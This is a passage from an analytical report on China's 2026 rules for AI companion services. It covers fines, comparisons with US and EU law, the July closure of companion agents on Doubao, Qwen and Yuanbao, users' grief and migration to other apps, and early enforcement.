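The CAC also dropped the pop-ups at first use and at each login but kept the one triggered by signs of dependence. Companies must still tell users by some effective means that they are talking to an AI. Judging by the evidence about disclosure, the CAC kept the wrong pop-up, because it reaches people when Laestadius and Campos-Castillo think it could hurt most. 段志超 and colleagues, by contrast, expect people who clearly know they are talking to a machine to be much less likely to become dependent, but the Oxford trial gives reason to doubt this.

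### Assessments and fines

The draft's security assessment had to cover compliance with Articles 8 to 20, which included the ban on designing for dependence and the duty to measure it. Article 23 of the Measures replaces this with a list of topics, including safety measures, training data, crisis response, hours of use and complaints. Dependence isn't on the list and, as Just Security notes, comes up only indirectly, for example in data on how long people stay. This weakens Just Security's claim that China assesses the risk of dependence before a product's launch. The political bans aren't listed either, so the assessment no longer helps show which aim mattered more to the CAC.

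A separate set of rules on AI ethics reviews, also from spring 2026, may fill part of the gap. The rules require outside experts to review certain systems that strongly affect people's emotions, and 段志超 and colleagues think these could include companion robots.

Geopolitechs described the new penalties as significantly stronger than the draft's, which included no fines. A company that refuses to correct a violation, or commits a serious one, faces a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan. The fine rises to between 100,000 and 200,000 yuan if the violation harms someone's life or health. The maximum is about $30,000, less than half a day's revenue for MiniMax's two companion apps in 2025. By comparison, New York can seek $15,000 for each day of a violation.

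The CAC could hardly have set higher fines, because a 2021 State Council notice caps fines created by departmental rules at these amounts. The cap affects the emotional duties towards adults most. Where another law already punishes a violation, that law applies. A serious breach of the Personal Information Protection Law can bring a fine of up to 5 percent of a company's annual turnover. The Law on the Protection of Minors sets fines of 100,000 to 1 million yuan, or a multiple of the illegal gains, for online services that induce addiction in minors, but it does not cover adults. If a company makes an adult dependent, the authorities' main threat is to halt new registrations or order the service to stop.

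### Names for what the rules protect

Winston Ma's phrase "emotional safety" was still in use after the rules were final. Park wrote in *China Bans AI Companions for Minors as First-of-Kind Regulation Takes Effect* that the final rules moved Chinese policy from content safety to what regulators were calling "emotional safety". The text of the Measures still doesn't use that term, and the longer list in Article 8 makes it even harder to argue that regulators had moved on from content.

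Zhao makes a more careful version of the argument in *China's new AI rules*, an analysis for the IAPP. Zhao writes that emotional dependence and manipulation raise problems well beyond traditional content moderation, and that the earlier rules dealt mainly with content safety, algorithms and data protection. This argument allows for the old controls to continue alongside the new ones, and they do. Fang, Dong and Yuan (2026), three lawyers at Zhong Lun, call the Measures a "relationship-safety framework" in *AI Companionship Without Manipulation*. That fits the text better than Ma's phrase, since the bans on catering to users, obstructing their exit and providing virtual partners to minors all concern a relationship, with the machine or with other people.

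Xin Yanyan, the Fudan University researcher, prefers the term "artificial intimacy". In an interview, Legal Affairs Reference's *Using Institutional Safeguards to Prevent the Risks of Artificial Intimacy* (2026), Xin describes how it could cause harm. A chatbot responds steadily and without friction, so people tell it more about themselves. Those disclosures help it find their weak points and keep them talking, while they lose the disagreement that friends would provide. Xin calls the result "emotional solipsism". The account persuasively explains why agreeable chatbots hold people's attention, but the trials so far give little reason to think that most users reach emotional solipsism.

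Xin also thinks regulators will have to keep balancing users' autonomy against their protection. The Measures mostly set that balance by age. Minors may not have an AI partner, while adults may have one with reminders. 董慧娟 and 汪彬 object that age is too crude a criterion, because a 40-year-old with a serious mental illness gets no special protection. They propose a risk assessment before people use the most immersive functions, modelled on the checks that financial firms make before selling risky investments, and users would have a right to challenge the result. This could help some very vulnerable people, but companion apps would have to collect mental health information from everyone who wanted an AI partner, which seems a serious drawback.

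### The American and European comparisons

According to Just Security, the main lesson for the United States is that China's design rules protect users of all ages. New laws in Oregon and Washington, which take effect on 1 January 2027, forbid certain manipulative tactics, such as messages that simulate abandonment, but only when the user is a minor. No American statute specifically for adults has a general ban on inducing dependence like China's. Just Security recommends that Congress treat dependence as a risk in its own right, but not that it copy the Chinese system.

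Roeingh, a legal trainee at the European Commission's AI Office writing in a personal capacity, makes a similar comparison with Europe. The EU's AI Act bans manipulation that distorts people's behaviour and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. Roeingh argues that this ban suits a single traceable decision, such as handing over one's savings, but not companions, because their harm builds up over months and no one conversation causes it. The Act also bans exploiting people who are vulnerable because of age, disability or social or economic circumstances, but this does not clearly cover someone going through a period of severe loneliness. The strictest duties in the Digital Services Act apply only to platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, and most companion apps are much smaller.

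Roeingh describes the gaps fairly but gives China too much credit for enforcement. Roeingh's evidence is that large platforms withdrew companion features when the Measures took effect, but that was the companies' own decision. In Europe, by contrast, Italy's data protection authority fined the maker of Replika €5 million in April 2025 over an inadequate privacy notice and missing age checks.

On 17 September 2026 the Commission proposed an EU KIDS Act, which would close part of the gap for minors. Companies would have to avoid features that simulate relationships likely to create emotional dependence. By default, a chatbot could not use what a minor had told it in earlier conversations. Unlike the Chinese ban, which covers the role a companion chatbot plays, this default would limit the memory that makes it feel like someone who knows you.

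Roeingh calls the Chinese approach broader, and for adults it clearly is. For minors, the European proposal would cover more products, because it includes general chatbots as well as companions. If it became law, it would protect a 15-year-old in Lyon who confides in an ordinary assistant, whereas the Chinese rules protect a 15-year-old in Chengdu who does the same only if those conversations count as sustained emotional interaction.

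## After 15 July 2026: companion features withdrawn and users' responses

The Measures allow adults to keep an AI partner, but many adults lost theirs when the rules took effect. Three of China's best-known general assistants, Tencent's Yuanbao, ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen, had offered "agents", customised chatbots with their own names and personalities. Users made agents to act as tutors, boyfriends, dead relatives or video game characters. All three companies closed the feature between 30 June and 15 July 2026.

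Nobody has published a count of the companions that disappeared. Doubao had more than 8 million agents in May 2024, according to Sixth Tone's *China's Chatbot Users Are Grieving the Loss of Their AI Partners* (2026). It had 26 million monthly users then, a small fraction of today's number. The headline of Stanciuc (2026), *China switched off millions of AI boyfriends overnight*, may therefore have the right order of magnitude, but the 8 million presumably included many tutors and assistants, and some users had made several agents each. The companies removed a feature from general assistants, although the article's summary says they pulled "their AI-companion apps". ByteDance's dedicated companion app, Mao Xiang, stayed open.

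### Notices and old conversations

| Assistant | Notice to users | Closure | Access to old chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yuanbao | Date unclear | 30 June | Ended at closure |
| Doubao | 3 July | 15 July | Until 15 October |
| Qwen | 4 July | 10 July for human-like and user-created agents, 15 July for the rest | Ended at closure |

Doubao users had 12 days' warning of the withdrawal. Chen (2026) reported in *Are we human?* that Doubao's notice attributed the change to "product function adjustments", not the new rules. Qwen users had between six and 11 days' warning, depending on the agent. Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared the notices in *When AI Companions Disappear* and could not tell whether the two dates Qwen gave meant two stages or a change of schedule. Beijing News reported in *告别“赛博恋人”？* (2026) that its reporters could still open recommended agents in both apps on the afternoon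 of 15 July. Doubao's agent tab had gone by the evening.

Qwen and Yuanbao told users to copy or screenshot their conversations before the closure. This is practical for a few exchanges but not for a long history. One Doubao user whom Sixth Tone interviewed had exchanged more than 35,000 messages with her agent, which would take more than 3,500 screenshots at ten messages per screen.

ByteDance was more generous, giving Doubao users three extra months, but accounts of that period conflict. Ma and Zhang (2026) reported in the state-run Global Times article *Chinese LLMs Doubao, Qwen to shut down personalized AI agents* that users could export their chats and that ByteDance would permanently delete the data on 15 October. But a user in the study by Yuan and colleagues reported finding no export option. According to Chen's account of the notice, after 15 October ByteDance would handle the data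 under its privacy policy and users could no longer view or recover it in the app, which leaves open whether the company kept any of it.

The notice directed users to a separate companion app, according to ChinaTechNews' *ByteDance, Alibaba pull AI companions as Beijing tightens rules* (2026). Sixth Tone described the three months as time to migrate characters to Mao Xiang, but also reported that the two apps' servers are not connected. Dao Insights' *Chatbot breakup* reports that chat memories cannot be transferred, so moving is much like starting a new relationship. A user could paste her AI boyfriend's description into Mao Xiang and get a character with the same name and manners, but without any memory of their chats.

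### What the rules required and what companies chose

The companies chose to close their agents, which the Measures did not require, and decided how long users would have to save their chats. The Measures oblige companies to give notice when a service ends and to let users copy their data, but Yuan and colleagues point out that they prescribe no uniform way of withdrawing a feature. The right to copy interaction data took effect on 15 July, the day Qwen's last agents went offline. If Alibaba still held the conversations then, a user could arguably have demanded a copy, though nobody appears to have tested this.

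Zhang Linghan, a Beijing legal scholar, gave the most convincing explanation for the withdrawals in Southern Metropolis Daily's *拟人化互动服务之变* (2026). An agent that starts as a tool for writing documents can become a companion, and so fall under the rules, if it remembers the user's feelings and keeps responding to them. Platforms had too many agents to check one by one, so they closed access to them to be safe. Zhang also complained that the rules give no measurable point at which a service induces addiction or a company must intervene.

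Tian Feng, who heads an AI research institute, told the same newspaper that user-made agents would expose the platforms to unlimited liability for moderation, and that separating them from the main app was the cheapest way to comply. Tian also said that Doubao and Qwen easily exceed the user threshold for a security assessment. Mao Xiang does too, so the threshold can't explain why ByteDance closed companions in Doubao and kept them in Mao Xiang.

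The risk to Doubao may explain it better. The fines are trivial for a company of ByteDance's size, but if an AI girlfriend inside Doubao had broken the rules, the authorities could have suspended the whole assistant. A similar violation on Mao Xiang would endanger only a companion app. Keeping companions in Doubao might also have required ByteDance to collect emergency contacts from far more people, since the Measures require them from every user of a covered service.

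Liu Dingding, an internet analyst whom Ma and Zhang interviewed, thought the companies were also cutting investment in a business with little commercial value. A free feature that earns little is easy to give up when the cost of moderating it rises. Yuan and colleagues caution that the timing does not prove the rules caused any particular closure. But three competitors closed the same feature within about two weeks of the deadline, so it's hard to believe the rules played no part.

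Closing the agents did not stop people from confiding in the assistants. A woman who has lost her AI husband can still tell Doubao about her day and get a kind answer, but without his name or voice. In the Oxford researchers' British survey, most companionship use took place on general assistants like Doubao. If Chinese habits are similar, the companies removed the feature that most obviously brought them under the Measures but left much of the emotional use in place.

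### The apps that stayed open

Some displaced users moved to dedicated companion apps. Sixth Tone's *China Bans AI Romantic Partners, Virtual Relatives for Minors* (2026) says several of these apps reported an influx of users from Doubao and Qwen and began requiring identity checks, but it gives no numbers.

The changes at these apps mostly concerned minors. According to Yuan and colleagues, Mao Xiang blocked some interactions in its minor mode and introduced two-hour reminders. Xingye asked minors for a guardian's details, offered them fewer characters and locked them out between 10 pm and 6 am. The Measures do not set a curfew, so Xingye seems to have chosen its own, perhaps borrowing from the rules on video games. Zhumengdao, whose operator the Shanghai authorities had summoned in 2025, promised clearer AI labels and a review of existing content.

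In August, a writer for People's Daily Overseas Edition tried EVE, MoMood and other apps for *给“AI陪伴”划定安全边界* (2026) and found that users who claimed to be over 18 had to enter their name, ID number and an emergency contact's phone number. This makes it harder for children to pass as adults, but it also links users' legal names to some of their most private conversations, which slightly strengthens the earlier worry about state access.

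Some of the clean-up began before the Measures took effect and owed much to reporting by the newspaper Southern Metropolis Daily. In late April and early May, its reporters tested several companion apps and found youth modes that users could skip with one tap, sexually suggestive characters, and intimate scenes for sale. One character told a supposed middle-school pupil that it was never too early for love. EchoMe's operator took the app down after the local cyberspace office intervened, and it had not returned by 21 July. MoMood suspended its service on 21 May. When the reporters tried it again on 14 July, users under 18 could choose only English practice or emotional counselling.

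A 15-year-old who may not have a virtual boyfriend could become just as attached to MoMood's virtual counsellor.

Another app, Miaowu Xiaoshouji, added identity checks but changed little else. After 15 July the reporters still found sexualised characters on it, including a 16-year-old girl, and a storyline about a romance with the user's younger sister.

### What users wrote on RedNote

Yuan and colleagues studied how users reacted on RedNote, or Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social network with about 400 million monthly users. They searched for posts published between 10 April, when the CAC issued the Measures, and 10 August, pairing terms for the shutdown with terms for AI companionship. They used a language model to screen the 4,035 usable posts and kept the 1,556 it classified as relevant. The model correctly identified 92.5 percent of the relevant posts in a test set of 200 that two researchers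 had labelled by hand. The team then sampled 120 posts from before, during and after the closure, but 31 had disappeared by the time they collected the discussions. They coded the remaining 89, along with 1,425 comments and 2,005 replies.

Many users responded to the closure by trying to save their companions. They saved chats and character descriptions, asked their companions to summarise their shared memories, and moved this material to other apps. Some kept their old accounts in case the companion came back. Others tried to rebuild the companion on a model they ran themselves, which gave them more control but required equipment and skill. When advised to do this, one person replied that they had no computer. Another user suggested saving the records first and rebuilding later.

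Moving the files often failed to bring back the companion. One user complained that the new version no longer seemed aware of their past and that it described events that had never happened. Another wrote that the companion's changed manner felt like losing a lover again. But some moves succeeded. One user could talk naturally with the transferred companion about details from earlier conversations, and another felt that the companion had returned once the character, model and memories were all in place.

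Judging by these reports, a legal right to copy chats seems less useful than it sounds. The copy preserves what the companion said, but the way it spoke depended on a particular model and memory system, which the company still owns and can change at any time.

Users disagreed about whom to blame. Some thought the regulation was the root cause and compared the platforms to students who had too little time to finish an exam. Others suspected ByteDance of ending a free service to push people towards a paid one. One user argued that if the rules had really forced Doubao to close its agents, the more permissive apps would have had to close theirs too, and called for a boycott of Mao Xiang. Another replied that Mao Xiang had different safeguards and was meant for role-play. Neither user could know ByteDance's motives, but the survival of other apps does count against the idea that the rules left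 no alternative.

Protesters shared complaint templates, planned appeals to consumer and telecommunications authorities, and encouraged one another to leave bad reviews. Some called people who moved to Mao Xiang traitors. Mao Xiang's users objected that a campaign against the app would hurt people who had nothing to do with Doubao's decision and were attached to their own companions.

The user proposals that Yuan and colleagues describe include stronger protection for minors, time reminders, longer notice, full exports and read-only access to old chats. One user would have accepted identity checks or reasonable fees if existing relationships could continue. Few of the proposals opposed all regulation. Several resemble what the Measures already require, which suggests that these users objected more to losing their companions than to the rules as written.

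The study can't show how common these responses were. The search terms favoured people who cared enough about an AI companion to post about losing it, so users who deleted the app without much concern would not appear. Some commenters may never have had a companion. The researchers also left out videos and stopped collecting data two months before Doubao's October deadline. Posts from after the closure were the most likely to have disappeared, with 14 of the 34 in the sample gone. Either the users or the platform may have deleted them. People on a Chinese network may also find it safer to blame ByteDance than a state agency, which would distort the argument over responsibility.

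### Grief and dependence

Winston Ma and others had welcomed the draft as a law that would protect people's emotions. In July, the rules that replaced it led companies to give users less than two weeks' notice before ending relationships that some valued more than any other. ChinaTechNews' *China wrestling with AI limits as tech gets more human-like* (2026) quotes a woman in Tianjin who wrote a memorial post for her "AI husband" of two years, which used to tell her "You've worked hard today."

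This grief shows that the attachment was strong, but to know whether it was harmful, one would have to look at the rest of the person's life. A supporter of the rules could answer that the grief is itself the harm the CAC was worried about. The questionnaire in the OpenAI and MIT trial counted distress at separation as a sign of emotional dependence, and by that measure the Tianjin woman was dependent. But people also grieve for friends and dogs, and few would conclude that they should never have had them.

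Two users in Sixth Tone's September report viewed the effects of their AI agents differently. Li, a 24-year-old postgraduate from Kunming, talked to an agent based on a video game character for more than five hours a day. She credits it with pulling her out of self-doubt. The other woman had modelled her agent on an ex-boyfriend, using recordings of his voice. Her 35,000 messages since the previous November averaged roughly 140 to 150 a day. She described the habit as an addiction that made her cling to the past.

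The second woman was surely the kind of user the rules were meant to help. When Doubao closed the agent, she joined a rights-protection group, moved her data to Mao Xiang and paid for another copy of her ex on a third platform. None of the replacements felt the same, and she said she would gladly pay Doubao to reopen the feature. The closure took away her companion without treating her dependence on it, and for a time she spent money trying to get it back.

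A user who loses a companion may still be better off a year later. The large French trial suggests that stopping might help some users in the long run, but it did not take a companion away from anyone who already loved one. No trial seems to have compared a sudden ending with a gradual one, and someone with suicidal thoughts could be in the most danger in the first few days after the loss.

The Measures are weakest when a company switches off a user's companion, because their duties on dependence and suicide apply while a service is running. The crisis duties took effect on the same day that Doubao and Qwen ended many of the conversations in which a user might have revealed suicidal thoughts.

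Some apps stayed open, which shows that companies had another choice. It would therefore be unfair to say that the CAC ordered them to end users' relationships with their AI companions. But the Measures left companies responsible for millions of user-created characters without a clear test for dependence. A cautious lawyer at a large company would probably advise closing the feature, and the CAC could have foreseen this.

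Better rules for ending companion services need not be expensive. Yuan and colleagues suggest complete exports, read-only access, and notices that separate what the law requires from what the company has decided. Chen Yu, who researches AI companionship at Fudan University, told Sixth Tone that platforms should give users ways to mourn and to save their memories. Read-only access seems the most promising, because users could reread old conversations without being drawn into new ones. A right to move a working companion to another app would be kinder in the short run, but any dependence on the companion would continue.

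### How commentators judged the rules in force

Phoebe Zhang, a senior reporter at the South China Morning Post who shares a name with the student in the New York Times article, thought the rules dealt only with the surface of the problem. In *China’s crackdown on AI companions won’t fill the emotional void*, Zhang (2026) described having tried AI relationships and understanding why people liked them. One woman in the column said that when she complained about her misfortunes, other people called her melodramatic and only the AI listened. Zhang wanted policymakers to find ways to support people like her.

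In March the National Health Commission and 24 other bodies issued a plan to improve mental health services and crisis intervention, according to Beijing Review's *Heart meets bot* (2026), which describes the system as still under construction. Zhang's criticism therefore holds for the people who lost companions in July. Better counselling in a few years is little help to someone who has nobody to talk to now, and many people who confide in chatbots want company more than treatment.

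Dao Insights, a site about Chinese business and consumers, disagreed, concluding that China was right to set ground rules. It described them as guidelines more than bans, which is accurate for adults, and welcomed the two-hour reminder as a break from the usual practice of keeping users locked in. It also repeated, without citing a source, the claim that the government wants to protect the birth rate. Stanciuc attributes the same suspicion only to "some", and the closures provided no further evidence for it.

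State media focused on children and older adults. Wang Zhechen, a psychology researcher at Fudan, told Xinhua that these groups may not use AI the most but become attached more easily, because it is always available and endlessly patient. Beijing Review described a 15-year-old patient at a Beijing psychiatric hospital who kept mentioning a friend she couldn't live without. Her therapist had to ask repeatedly before learning that the friend was a chatbot. A psychotherapist at the hospital said that more adolescents who relied too heavily on AI were seeking help. The hospital's account is better evidence than the American cases officials had relied on during the consultation, though it includes no figures.

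Officials often cite a survey of 8,563 minors in which a fifth said they would rather talk to AI. The magazine's wording suggests that this was a fifth of the children who had used AI, or about 13 percent of everyone surveyed.

Coverage of older people is more positive. Beijing Review's *New rules to reduce emotional dependency on AI* (2026) opens with a 78-year-old retired teacher in Changchun who talks to her smart speaker every day and likes that it never loses patience when she repeats herself. The article then praises rules against becoming too attached to such machines. Her use of the speaker and the rules can both be reasonable, since she seems to be coping well and has a daughter who helps her with the technology. But the speaker has much the same appeal as the chatbot that worries the girl's therapist. The two users differ in the rest of their lives, which a company can hardly see.

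On 5 November, China Daily's *Boundaries set for AI companionship* (2026) argued for limits using the examples of people who still found chatbots useful. Zhao Jie, a 27-year-old office worker in Beijing, had become so dependent on a chatbot that she felt anxious without it, and she eventually went back to counselling. A 23-year-old doctoral student said he was happy to spend more than ten hours a day with AI, for both study and comfort. The article doesn't describe either of them as having an AI partner. If they were using general assistants, the July closures would have made little difference to them, and the two-hour reminder might not apply either.

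### Enforcement and usage data up to December 2026

As of early December, there appears to be no public record of a fine under the Measures or of a case against any company for making adults dependent. The known actions mostly concern sexual content and minors, and some came before the rules took effect. The Shanghai cyberspace office announced on 26 June that platforms had removed more than 14,000 agents that broke the rules. According to Ma and Zhang, the ones MiniMax removed included some that facilitated sports gambling.

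Five days after the Measures took effect, the CAC publicised a four-month national campaign to protect minors online. Southern Metropolis Daily's *AI伴侣乱象调查续* (2026) lists AI characters with suggestive output among its first targets, along with pornographic comics and the exposure of children's private information. A later stage was to check whether minors could leave minor mode and whether it contained addictive features. The check for addictive features is close to the emotional duties, but it covers only children. Readers could learn little about dependence from the campaign's totals unless the CAC reported it separately.

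In November, Apple took Talkie, MiniMax's companion app for users outside China, off its App Store over sexual content, according to AppleInsider's *AI chatbot companion app Talkie pulled from Apple App Store after investigation* (2026). This prominent removal was unrelated to the Measures.

Compliance is also hard to judge from outside. Yao Rong, an education professor at East China Normal University, told People's Daily Overseas Edition that pop-ups and a minor mode are not enough to show that a platform has done its duty. Yao said it also matters whether the platform's design keeps users talking and whether it acts effectively when it finds a risk. A journalist can check in five minutes whether an app asks for an ID number, but finding out whether it encourages dependence would take weeks of conversation or access to the company's records.

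Public complaints are a poor measure of how users responded. Beijing News found 344 complaints about agents on a consumer site on 15 July, but these included ordinary billing disputes. One user had paid for unlimited chats with an "AI girlfriend" and then learned that they required a more expensive membership. Another, who claimed to be a minor, complained that an app had restricted a companion they had paid for. If this is true, the ban on intimate relationships for minors was working as intended, although the user said they had received no warning and could not reach customer service.

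The large-scale test that Sofi had hoped for in January has produced no results so far. Human takeovers may never be tested at that scale, because the final rules do not require them. The only information on compliance costs is that Bai Runxuan, an industry analyst quoted by People's Daily Overseas Edition, expects them to rise.

The reminder's effect could still be tested, but no app seems to have published figures on how long people stayed before and after it was introduced. The average in China Daily's November report, 168 sessions per person per month on AI social apps, dates from spring 2025. Even new figures would be hard to interpret. Companion apps gained users from Doubao and Qwen in the month they introduced the reminders. People who follow a lost companion to another app are probably heavier users than average, so average time per user could rise even if every reminder worked.

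Provincial cyberspace offices probably already have the best data, including the figures that Sofi wanted, because companies must include hours of use in their security assessments. If the CAC published those hours by app and age group, outsiders could at least see whether long sessions became rarer on Xingye, which kept its companions throughout.
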